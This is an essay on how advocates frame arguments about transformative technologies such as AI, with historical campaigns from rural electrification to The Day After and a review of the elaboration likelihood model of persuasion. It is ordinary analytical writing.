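# Abstract arguments and personal stakes in public advocacy about transformative technology

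## The argument, the audience and what counts as persuasion

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change society about as much as farming or industry did. Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists, writers and campaigners have tried to convince the public that such a technology was coming, whether atomic energy, settlements in space, molecular manufacturing or, above all, artificial intelligence (AI). Some wanted to speed it up and others to stop it, but most argued from general principles to a conclusion about the future of humanity. Their general audience, people with no prior interest or training in the subject, more often wanted to know how the change would affect their jobs, health and children.

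An advocate can make the same claim about the future through a theory-first argument or through personal-stakes framing. A theory-first argument reasons from general premises to a conclusion, while personal-stakes framing starts from what the listener or the listener's family stands to gain or lose.

The size of the claim is hard to get across. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human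 power and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a similar distinction. Consulting firms already spoke of AI transforming business, and mass surveillance might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, but such effects fall far short of an industrial revolution.

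### The intelligence explosion

Much AI advocacy rests on a few sentences that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes and unpacks them in a paper that treats the idea as a serious argument, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. Written out as premises, with one that Good left mostly unspoken, the reasoning is this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
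2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
4. That machine and its successors will use their skill to design better machines, and the gains will not soon run out.

Conclusion: machine intelligence will improve itself rapidly, in an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence will fall far behind.

A machine better than people at design can design something better than the best machine people could build. Since people built this machine, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine and to each one after it.

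Good offered the third premise as a forecast, "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The century ended without such a machine, which counts against the date but not the logic. The fourth premise is easier to challenge. A reader of the *FAI FAQ draft*, a plain-language explainer posted online for comment, asked whether each gain in intelligence might be exponentially harder than the last, so that the loop stalls. *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of an e-book for lay readers, describes a program that did stall. Eurisko rewrote some of its own rules of thumb, used the better rules to make a few more changes, and then stopped improving. The e-book's answer is that Eurisko began far below human ability and that a more sophisticated system would keep going. That may be right, but it is a claim about how hard AI research is, which no definition of ultraintelligence can settle.

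Chalmers's own, more guarded version says that human-level AI will arrive, then AI beyond any human, then AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless disaster, disinclination or deliberate prevention stops it. Chalmers values numbering the premises because it lets opponents see exactly which one they have to deny, and what they must accept if they do.

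"Singularity" is a looser word with several meanings. Here it means the predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to predict with present models, which is close to how the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used it in a 1993 paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), separated three schools: one extrapolates accelerating change, one holds that the future beyond superhuman minds is unknowable, and one expects Good's feedback loop. Their strong forms contradict one another. For example, nobody can consistently forecast the technology of 2099 from a smooth curve and also hold that the years after superhuman AI are beyond prediction.

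### Who makes the case

Some advocates mainly promise benefits, most famously the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the idea of accelerating change, while Vinge mainly warned of dangers. Many, including Chalmers, do both. He writes that an intelligence explosion might bring a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, or an end to the human race. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was formerly called, declined to forecast either outcome. Its stated aim was to work out how to make the consequences good, and it saw no point in intervening if the result was fixed in advance.

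Good is harder to classify. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which is also the first quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. But his famous line about "the last invention that man need ever make" adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Vinge (1993) kept the condition when quoting Good, but Chalmers's quotation stops just before it, so the warning reads like an advertisement.

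### One claim, two openings

Suppose an advocate wants to argue that AI able to improve AI could take the future out of human hands. A theory-first speech might begin:

> Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine more intelligent than any person would be better at designing them, and the machines it designed would be better still. After enough rounds of this, what happens depends on what the machines are trying to do.

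A personal-stakes speech might begin:

> You may know a child who started school this year. By the time she looks for work, computers may do every job she could train for, including building better computers. Then her income and safety would depend on systems that no one she votes for can control.

Neither argument is complete. The first gives a reason to think computers will get that good, but leaves the listener to work out why it matters in daily life. The second gives a parent a reason to keep listening but doesn't support the prediction. A hopeful advocate could also make the second kind of argument, starting with a father who has dementia and a machine that finds the cure.

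Real openings that start with theory can be far more remote from the reader's life than this sample. *Intelligence Explosion* asks the reader to imagine being a disembodied spirit who watches the universe for nine billion dull years, until a molecule copies itself. It then moves through squirrels, chimpanzees, farming and self-modifying programs. The reader's stake appears in the last line, where "our future" depends on the machines' goals. Experiments could test whether readers respond better to the child than to the spirit, and psychologists have studied the effects of personal relevance for decades.

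### Five outcomes

Any such test needs a measure of success, and advocates often run several together. Health communicators commonly divide persuasion into attention, comprehension and acceptance, the three phases that the UNC School of Medicine's *Information Processing Paradigm* lists. Campaigns about technology usually want more than acceptance, so five outcomes are worth keeping apart:

- attention: people notice the message;
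- belief: they think its claim is true, or likely;
- concern: they worry about what it describes;
- salience: they rank the issue high among the problems they care about;
- action: they vote, give money, change jobs or otherwise spend something on it.

The idea of the Singularity has long attracted attention without belief. In 2007, Yudkowsky complained of people who read a blog post about a newspaper article, missed all three schools of thought, and concluded that some "crazy nerds" had founded a "geek religion". Closer attention did not necessarily persuade people. A science journalist interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and later devoted a Scientific American article, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, to his views, but still grouped them with belief in the resurrection of Jesus as "preposterous" things that smart people believe.

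People can also believe an argument without being worried by it. Chalmers set the time limit for human-level AI at "within centuries", because a longer limit makes the premise easier to defend. But the longer limit also lets a listener accept the argument in full without worrying, since human-level AI might not arrive in their lifetime.

American polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that many people worry about AI without ranking it among their top voting issues. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans chose "too fast" in an AP-NORC survey. Three weeks later, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. In May, health care costs, the deficit and inflation had headed a list of national problems in *Americans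 See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026). The surveys used different questions, and some people who chose "the economy" may have had AI in mind. Still, a campaigner who quotes the 64% as proof that voters will punish a candidate over AI is treating a measure of concern as a measure of how people will vote.

Concern about AI in general also differs from concern for oneself. Gallup found that 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Attitudes also vary by country. Across 37 countries, optimism about AI outweighed concern, though Western countries showed high levels of worry (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). An opening that reassures one audience may therefore address a fear that other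 audiences don't have.

The clearest experimental evidence that the most persuasive message depends on the outcome measured comes from climate research. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested a set of messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One raised belief the most, by 2.3%. Another raised policy support the most, by 2.6%, and a third raised willingness to share information by 12.1%. None of the messages or exercises got people to do more of a task that led to real trees being planted.

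### Inferential distance

Advocates have their own explanation for why people can pay attention to an argument without coming to believe it. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* discusses how many intermediate ideas separate what a listener already accepts from what a speaker wants to conclude. In a band of at most 200 hunter-gatherers without writing, everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis only had to say where it was, without explaining what an oasis is or why water is good. Humans therefore evolved to expect one step to be enough. When someone makes a claim with no visible support, listeners infer that the speaker is a liar or a fool.

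In Yudkowsky's example, a biologist defends evolution as "the simplest explanation", which a physicist would find a strong argument. Someone who never learned why scientists value simplicity finds it only mildly interesting, sees the biologist treat it as decisive, and concludes that the biologist is infatuated with a pet theory. The usual mistake is to go back one step when the listener needs two or more. The essay offers no evidence for the hunter-gatherer story, but its practical advice, to start from something the audience already accepts and supply every step, can stand without it.

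The argument for AI risk has several such steps. One is that a machine could do great harm without hating anybody. The Singularity Institute argued that the danger came from indifference, since an AI might compete for resources that people need to live, and dismissed the resentful "robot rebellion" as science fiction. A listener who has never encountered the idea of harm through indifference will assume the argument is about a robot rebellion, as in a film. Muehlhauser's readers similarly mistook a claim about the largest change in recorded history for a familiar business slogan.

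Inferential distance, though, is a little too comfortable an explanation of disagreement for the person giving it, because it implies that anyone who disagrees has missed something. (Yudkowsky did warn that audiences find any hint of this condescending.) One philosopher heard Chalmers go through every step of the argument and still doubted one of them. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher said that few in the room seemed impressed, and complained that Chalmers refused to define the levels of AI in the premises. Chalmers's published paper does define them, by comparison with human intelligence, and grants that someone might deny that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured and compared.

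### Small doubts, multiplied

A listener need not doubt any step very much. Take five premises: intelligence can be compared across people and machines; human-level AI is possible; someone will build it within the listener's lifetime; it will be able to improve AI design; and the improvements will compound. Suppose the listener gives each an 80% chance, and suppose the five are independent. The chance that all of them hold is

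0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A listener can agree with all five premises of an argument and still consistently think its conclusion is probably false. If she is 80% confident in each premise, her confidence in all five together is about 33%. An advocate who is 95% confident in each gets 77%. They differ by only 15 points on each premise, so a conversation about any single one will feel like near-agreement, even though they end up on opposite sides of the question. To reach even odds, the listener would have to raise her confidence in every premise to about 87%.

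The usual reply is that the premises are not independent, so the correct calculation multiplies *conditional* probabilities: the chance of the first premise, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If human-level AI exists, then AI research has gone well, which makes the later steps more likely too. Someone who gives the first premise 80% and each of the other four 95%, given the earlier ones, should give all five together 65%. If the five premises are either all true or all false, the total is 80%.

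*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI and mathematics, illustrates the error with an election. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March Trump had cleared four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets put the nomination at 75%. The entry allows that a low forecast in August may have been reasonable, but argues that Silver failed to imagine how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to get through the first four stages. It adds that people drift toward middling guesses, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing more stages. The multiplication rule is sound, but people apply it to bad estimates, and one election cannot show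 how often they do so.

Advocates also reply that several routes could lead to the same outcome. Vinge listed four, through computers, networks, human-computer interfaces and biology. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* gives a modern version with three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. If better software alone cannot sustain an explosion, software and chip technology together still might. Two independent routes at 33% each would give a 55% chance that at least one succeeds, and three would give 70%. But these routes are correlated too, because all of Forethought's loops need AI that can do research and would fail without it. Correlation makes a chain of premises more likely to hold, but it also reduces how much each extra route adds to the chance of success. Advocates can also inflate their estimates by listing more routes, just as sceptics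 can lower theirs by listing more stages.

A listener who gives the conclusion a 33% probability has rejected it in the ordinary sense, but still grants a one-in-three chance of something Chalmers ranked among the most important events in the planet's history. Chalmers thought even a small chance was reason enough to think about how to influence the outcome. On that view, an advocate can fail to convince the listener that the conclusion is true and still have a good case for concern.

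## Earlier campaigns: farm electricity, atomic weapons, space colonies and nanotechnology, 1938–1990

Earlier advocates of new technology could also open with either abstract arguments or personal stakes, and what happened to them is documented. The clearest case of personal-stakes framing comes from the rural United States in the 1930s, when the federal government wanted farmers to use electricity.

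### The electric circus

In 1935 about 11% of US farms had electricity from a power station. That year President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build lines that power companies thought unprofitable. But *Women work particularly well in community organizations*, by Plutshack, Merck and Free, describes farmers who joined a cooperative, connected the house and bought nothing but lights. Lights used so little power that a cooperative whose members bought nothing else would struggle to repay its loan.

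The Rural Electrification Administration took farm equipment to farmers in a travelling show that people called the electric circus. *Rural Lines—USA*, the agency's own history, dates the first tour to 1938, while historians at Duke University date it to 1939. Staff pitched a tent with 1,000 seats in a pasture, and audiences of 500 to 800 arrived early in the morning and stayed until after dark. The last Iowa stop of 1938 was so cold that staff handed out grocery bags and rubber bands for people to wear over their shoes.

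A stop near Comanche, Texas, in December 1939 was typical. Engineers showed how small motors could grind feed, shell corn and help with irrigation. In the main tent, home economists demonstrated washing machines and refrigerators, and the local women's club sold hot food cooked in an all-electric lunch tent. The newspaper notice described electricity as "Mr. Kilowatt", a new farmhand who never slept.

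Roosevelt's government believed that electricity would modernise rural America and develop its economy. Its publicity mentioned modern living but spent far more time on chores. In one booklet, quoted in *Meet Mr. Kilowatt* (Free, 2017), the REA told farmers not to waste time picturing electric toasters and to begin with everyday jobs around the house and barn. Another booklet cited an engineering society's finding that electric light saved a farmer 1.9 hours of indoor chores a day compared with gas. Louisan Mamer, who worked for the show, read out testimony from farm women who already had electricity, according to Blakemore on History.com. At a four-day appliance school in Comanche County, the REA had women compare the running cost of an electric stove with that of their own. One of them asked if it could cook enough beans for eight farmhands.

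By the REA's count, more than 400,000 people had seen the show by the end of 1940. Indiana Connection, a magazine for cooperative members, credits Mamer with reaching over a million in 26 states by 1941. The share of farms with electricity more than doubled between 1935 and mid-1939, but much of that growth came before the show and so cannot be credited to it. Time's *Electrified Thumb* put the share at nearly 20% while Frank Murphy was still governor of Michigan, so no later than 1938. Cheap loans contributed a lot to the growth, and so did engineering that cut REA borrowers' cost for a mile of line from at least $1,500 to under $825.

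A better measure of the show is whether people who lived near a stop went on to use more power. Free, Plutshack and colleagues (2022), in *Rural Electrification*, compared cooperatives within reach of the show with similar ones that were too far away. One matching method gave an extra 64 kilowatt-hours a year per residential customer, give or take 54, and another gave 90, give or take 70. The REA calculated that 90 kilowatt-hours would milk 2,700 cows. The margins are wide, and the REA did not choose its stops at random and may have favoured places that were already keen. Still, very few campaigns for a new technology have any such estimate of what people did with their money.

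The appliance school suggests that the REA had not simply found the right message. The women had personal stakes in electricity, but not quite the ones the REA had prepared for. Their liveliest discussion was about better lighting and hot lunches in the schools, and Plutshack and her co-authors found no record that the appliance school sold a single appliance.

### Things people can try and watch

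Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas and products spread, identified five attributes that affect how fast people adopt an innovation. What counts is how the adopter sees each one:

- relative advantage: how much better it seems than whatever it replaces;
- compatibility: how well it fits the adopter's values, experience and needs;
- complexity: how hard it seems to understand and use;
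- trialability: whether people can try it on a small scale first;
- observability: whether other people can see the results.

Farm electricity did well on all five attributes. The stove calculation addressed relative advantage. For compatibility, REA booklets appealed to people's pride in their self-sufficiency by praising farmers who had built electric chick brooders from scrap lumber. A farm wife could watch someone else bake in an electric oven to judge whether it was too complicated. She could also start with just an iron, usually the first appliance a family bought. Anyone passing after dark could see which farms had lights.

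Advocates of an unbuilt technology can appeal only to its relative advantage. They can claim that this advantage is enormous, but listeners cannot try the technology for a week or ask a neighbour how well it works. Listeners have to rely on the advocates' description to judge how complex it is and whether it would fit their lives. The inferential distance was shorter for a farmer at the show, who could skip the theory of electromagnetism because he could see the motor running.

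Rogers reported that the five attributes explain between 49% and 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread, a figure also given on Legal Evolution, a website about innovation in law. This range provides little information about predicted technologies.

The studies behind the figure covered innovations that people could already adopt. They often measured opinions after adoption, when adopters had reason to speak well of their choice. Applying the five attributes to machines that do not exist is a reasonable extrapolation, but still an extrapolation.

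Warnings are also at a disadvantage because they ask people to act now to avoid something unwanted later. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, argued that people are slow to adopt such measures, partly because the reward is so delayed. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples. When prevention works, nobody can point to the burglary or war that it prevented.

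### The scientists and the survivors

The physicists who had built the atomic bomb began campaigning within months of its use. In March 1946 the new Federation of American Scientists published their best-known book, *One World or None*, with essays by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and others. Its main argument, made from theory, was that other countries could build bombs within a few years and no defence would stop them all, so only international control could keep cities safe. The first premise held up well, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

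Even the scientists' most theoretical book had one chapter that appealed to readers' personal stakes. In it, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected Hiroshima after the bombing, described what he had seen there as if it had happened in Manhattan, street by street, so that American readers could picture their own dead.

John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which filled an entire issue of the New Yorker in August 1946, contained almost no argument and recommended no policy. Hersey followed six survivors, beginning with what each was doing when the bomb went off. One, a clerk, was turning her head to speak to the woman at the next desk. The victims were citizens of a country that readers had been at war with a year earlier, and Hersey's method was to make the six survivors familiar enough that readers cared about their injuries.

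The New Yorker issue containing Hersey's article sold out, and ABC radio broadcast the whole text over four evenings. The scientists' book, *One World or None*, sold about 100,000 copies. Sales and broadcasts do not measure what readers thought. Letters to the New Yorker were mostly approving, but people who write to a magazine are not a representative sample of the public. Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart's *American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age* (1948) drew on national surveys from the summer of 1946, after the scientists' book and just before Hersey's article. It found that most Americans saw a real danger of atomic attack on their country, but few said that they worried much about it.

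The scientists' clearest political success came four weeks before Hersey's article and owed nothing to it. After they lobbied hard against a bill that gave the military a larger role, Congress put atomic energy under civilian control in a law that President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. They did not achieve international control, the conclusion of their main argument. By 1947 David Lilienthal, who chaired the new Atomic Energy Commission, was complaining about "scaring the daylights out of everyone". *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) quotes this remark alongside very similar complaints from 1983.

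### *The Day After*

Those later complaints were about *The Day After*, a television film that ABC broadcast to about 100 million people on 20 November 1983. It follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman around Kansas City before, during and after a nuclear war. Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive behind it, wanted to show what would happen to ordinary people, without scenes in the president's bunker. Nicholas Meyer, the director, hoped to reach "the guy who's waiting for *The Flying Nun* to come on".

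Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the building of new weapons by both superpowers, tried to make the film even more personal for viewers. They organised viewing parties for families and neighbours, and wanted advertisements to carry local telephone numbers as well as a national one. The other side also appealed to people's own homes. Thomas Jones, a Defense Department official, had said that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels to go around, because people could dig a ditch and cover it with a door and some dirt. The film was partly a reply to that kind of reassurance.

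*The Day After* has a very high reputation. GBH's *Forty years after "The Day After"* (2023) interviewed David Craig, whose book on the film is subtitled *How "The Day After" Helped End the Cold War*. The audience studies support a more modest claim about the film's influence.

*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reported national telephone interviews from the evening of the broadcast, 510 before the film and 418 after it. Support for a freeze did not change, and neither did views on how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. The one significant shift favoured President Reagan, as the share who refused to say whether he or the Democrat Walter Mondale was likelier to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. Two separate samples of that size could miss a real change of about five points, so the result rules out a large swing in opinion but not a small one. A later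 version, *Before and after the day after*, also looked at messages to Congress, the White House and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement against nuclear weapons.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached a different conclusion. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and surveyed the same people again afterwards, asking less about government policy and more about the respondents themselves. After the broadcast, nuclear war was more salient to respondents, and they thought they were less likely to survive one, had less wish to survive it, and felt less able to do anything to prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

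Many of the changes appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this to the controversy, which had filled newspapers for weeks, and they may be right. But three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva as new American missiles arrived in West Germany, and a before-and-after survey cannot easily separate the film's effects from those of the news. Intentions to act rose more among viewers than among non-viewers, which is better evidence that the film itself had an effect, although viewers had chosen to watch and may not have acted on their intentions.

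The two studies are mostly consistent when each outcome is considered separately. The film and the argument around it probably raised the issue's salience and strengthened some people's intentions to act, while views on weapons policy did not change. The studies disagree about whether estimates of the likelihood of war changed, but Adams's respondents had had at most a few hours to think about the film. Policy views also had little room to change, since polls in 1982 had already found that as many as eight in ten Americans favoured a freeze and about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to one.

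The film also did not terrify the country, although many psychiatrists and columnists had expected it to. Hotlines for distressed viewers stayed largely silent. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), which surveyed parents by telephone the night after the broadcast, found that children had not been very upset overall and that older children were more upset than younger ones.

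Viewers could draw opposite policy conclusions from the film. Freeze campaigners thought it made their case. Reagan said that nuclear war would be horrible, "which is why we're doing what we're doing", and Secretary of State George Shultz made much the same argument on ABC straight after the broadcast. A television news programme followed two families who had already taken opposite sides. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, called the film a slap in the face to complacent people, and the Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda. Both families understood the personal stakes, but they disagreed about the theoretical question of whether more weapons made war less likely.

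Reagan may be the strongest case for the film's influence, since he wrote in his memoirs that it left him "greatly depressed". But Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy, and Reagan went ahead with the missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence. The arms treaty of 1987 came four years after the film, so crediting the film with it would require ruling out other causes from those years.

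### A home at L5

Advocates of space colonies could not point to an event like Hiroshima. In 1969 Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, asked his students whether a planet's surface was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. He decided it was not. In a 1974 article in Physics Today he argued that people could build huge rotating habitats from lunar material, power them with constant sunlight and eventually move heavy industry off the Earth. He gave 1988 as the earliest date for the first habitat, which would house 10,000 people.

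O'Neill argued from energy, materials and the limits to growth on one planet, but he was good at making space colonies feel like somewhere to live. His book *The High Frontier* (1977) included letters home from an imaginary couple who had emigrated. Paintings from a NASA summer study showed rivers, lawns and houses curving up the inside of a cylinder. W. Patrick McCray's *The Visioneers* (2013) is the main history of O'Neill's movement and of the nanotechnology campaign that grew partly out of it. Its title refers to people who combine a broad vision of the future with detailed engineering and a talent for promotion.

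Supporters of space colonies founded the L5 Society in 1975 and named it after a point in the Moon's orbit where a colony could keep a stable position. Its stated aim was to disband at a mass meeting at L5. This framing made the stakes about as personal as possible, because members were planning to move there themselves.

O'Neill's case for space colonies persuaded a small number of people. The L5 Society had around 10,000 members at its height. In 1979 and 1980 it lobbied against a United Nations treaty on the Moon that its members thought would block private development, and the United States never joined the treaty. The Society was not the only opponent, but its campaign contributed to that result. His case did not win over a general audience. Senator William Proxmire saw O'Neill's ideas on television in 1977 and promised not a penny for the "nutty fantasy", and Congress never paid for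 a colony. The Society merged with another group in 1987, a year before the earliest date O'Neill had given for a colony.

The members and anyone who saw the paintings could imagine the colonies' lawns in detail, but a reader who wanted a house there had nothing to buy and no date to rely on. The vivid pictures made the colonies attractive to people who already thought them possible, but there is little sign that they persuaded many others that colonies could be built.

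### *Engines of Creation* and the two paragraphs

Eric Drexler had worked with O'Neill on space hardware as a student. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed molecular-scale machines called "assemblers" that would build things by putting atoms in place. Drexler had a partial precedent in living cells, which contain molecular machines that assemble proteins from instructions. Machines of that size are therefore possible, and engineers might design others that could do more. The last step is the hard one, because cells provide only an analogy for what an assembler would do, rather than evidence of it.

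According to the book, readers' own lives were at stake. Assemblers would lead to machines that repaired cells, cured diseases and reversed ageing, perhaps in time for some readers. Assemblers might also get out of control and copy themselves until they had consumed the living world, a danger that became famous as "grey goo". Drexler and Christine Peterson set up the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the public for both prospects.

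The word "nanotechnology" caught on, but by the time the US government began a large research programme in 2000, it mostly referred to new materials, coatings and electronics. Drexler's version, which Singularity advocates had adopted, embarrassed many of the scientists who were getting the money. By 2003 the main public argument about his idea was over whether it was frightening people. That year the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in a published exchange with Drexler that assemblers could not work, and accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children".

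Most people had not heard enough about nanotechnology to be frightened of it. Dan Kahan, Donald Braman and colleagues made use of this in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), an experiment with about 1,850 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about the subject. One group read only a short definition, while the other also read two balanced paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks. Everyone then said whether they thought the benefits would outweigh the risks.

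The researchers had also measured people's values. Some respondents favoured individual freedom and respect for rank and authority, and others favoured equality and collective responsibility. Roughly 60% of each group expected more benefit than risk if they had not read the paragraphs. Among those who had read the same balanced paragraphs, the estimated share was about 86% in the first group and 23% in the second.

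This result counts against the view that public disagreement comes from missing steps in an argument. It resembles the case of the Levys and the Bartons, but with random assignment. However, participants read only two paragraphs, which concerned nanotechnology in the later, less radical sense. The experiment also did not vary how much the technology would affect the reader personally, so it does not show whether a more personal message would have divided people less.

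### Examples, visible use and dates

| Campaign | Existing example | What people could see or try | When it would affect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm electricity | Towns and neighbouring farms | The equipment itself | When the line reached the farm |
| Atomic weapons | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Photographs, survivors' accounts, a film | Possibly any day |
| Space colonies | None | Paintings and imaginary letters | 1988 at the earliest |
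| Drexler's nanotechnology | Living cells, by analogy | Descriptions and drawings | Some decades away |

All four campaigns had personal material, so having it cannot explain why their results differed so much. They varied much more in the real examples they could draw on. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) cite such examples in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* when they defend *The Day After* as a model for AI campaigns. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983 because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That seems right about the film, but it makes the film a poor guide to campaigns about something that has never happened.

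Distance in time also mattered, but its effect was less straightforward. Nuclear war could have come at any moment, yet most Americans in 1946 did not worry much about it. A near date probably helps a campaign most when people can do something before it arrives. A farmer could pay $5 to join the cooperative and get electricity at home. One Georgia farmer who lived too far from the line spent $50 to move his house closer. Someone who watched *The Day After* could join a march, but she would benefit only if two governments changed course, and then she would benefit whether or not she had marched.

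The campaigns differed in more than what they asked for. Farm electricity was visible and close at hand, and it came with cheap government loans. Four cases cannot show which of these differences affected the outcomes, or how much the personal appeal added. To find out, researchers need to give people the same argument and vary only whether the issue affects them personally.

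## Personal relevance and self-interest in persuasion experiments since 1979

In the late 1970s, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played students recorded arguments for a compulsory final exam and varied whether the exam would be introduced soon enough to affect them. The researchers expected personal relevance to change how the students made up their minds, not simply to win more of them over. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981) reports the experiment.

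### Two routes to persuasion

The experiment was an early test of what Petty and Cacioppo called the elaboration likelihood model. By "elaboration" they meant thinking about the merits of an argument, for instance by looking for objections or connecting it to things one already knows. Nobody has time to do this for every speech and advertisement, so people have to be selective. The theory describes the process roughly like this:

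1. Someone meets a message and is more or less motivated to think about it. Personal relevance raises motivation, and some people enjoy thinking more than others do.
2. She also needs to be able to think about it. Distraction makes this harder, and knowing something about the subject makes it easier.
3. If she has enough motivation and ability, she takes the "central route" and weighs the arguments. Strong ones produce mostly favourable thoughts, which move her towards the speaker's view. Weak ones produce objections, which can leave her further from it than she began.
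4. If she lacks either, she takes the "peripheral route" and relies on a cue that takes little effort to use, such as the speaker's expertise or charm.
5. Opinions that she forms by the central route tend to last longer and to predict her behaviour better.

Most real cases fall between the two routes. Petty and colleagues gave two reasons why relevance should make people more likely to take the central one. Being wrong has worse consequences when the issue affects you, so it is worth some effort to be right. People also tend to know more about their own affairs, which makes related arguments easier to judge.

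If this is correct, making an issue personal is risky for a speaker, because listeners examine the arguments more closely, which helps only if the arguments are good. Petty and Cacioppo wrote in the title of a 1979 paper that issue involvement, the psychologists' term for personal relevance, "can increase or decrease persuasion". Relevance also changed the effect of rhetorical questions in a related experiment. The questions made students think harder about a message that did not concern them, but disrupted their thinking about one that did.

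Chaiken (1980) had already found signs of the two routes. Involved people changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Uninvolved people responded to the speaker's likability but not to the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues saw a weakness in this design, because six arguments look better than two even to someone who has ignored their content. They therefore put eight arguments in every recording and varied their quality.

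### The exam experiment

The 145 University of Missouri undergraduates took part for extra credit. They believed that the university's new chancellor was collecting ideas for reform and that they were rating recordings for a campus radio station. Over headphones, each student heard the same man argue that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate. Half had read that the changes would take effect the following year, and half that they would take effect in ten years. Half thought the argument came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and half thought a class at a local high school had prepared it.

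The strong version of the recording offered data, such as a reversal of declining standardised test scores at other universities with such exams. The weak version relied more on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author who had taken a comprehensive exam and now held a prestigious academic post. Each of the eight combinations of date, source and argument had its own group of about 18 students.

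| Exam would start | Expert source, strong arguments | Expert source, weak arguments | High-school class, strong arguments | High-school class, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Scores are in standard deviations, and a higher score means more support for the exam. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18.

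Among students who expected the exam next year, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 on average, while the expert source beat the high-school class by only 0.1. Among those who expected it in ten years, the differences were about 0.3 for argument quality and 0.7 for expertise. The effects of argument quality and expertise thus depended on relevance, which statisticians call an interaction. The interaction with argument quality was significant at p < 0.02, while the one with expertise only just reached p < 0.05.

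Relevance had little effect by itself. The averages of the four scores in each row differ by about 0.1, and relevance had no significant overall effect. Only two groups supported the exam significantly more than the students who had heard nothing, and both had heard strong arguments for an exam due the following year. Relevance therefore increased the effect of argument quality rather than replacing it.

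The table also suggests that an unknown speaker with a good case would have the most to gain from making it personal, and a famous speaker with a poor case the most to lose. When the exam was one year off instead of ten, the score for strong arguments from the high-school class rose from −0.12 to 0.61, while the score for weak arguments from the Carnegie Commission fell from 0.25 to −0.38. But the groups were small, and neither change was statistically reliable on its own.

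Personal relevance is different from a personal story, since a speech can be about the listener's own future and still argue from data. In this experiment, the anecdotes were in the weak version, and relevance made them less persuasive, at least when they came from the expert.

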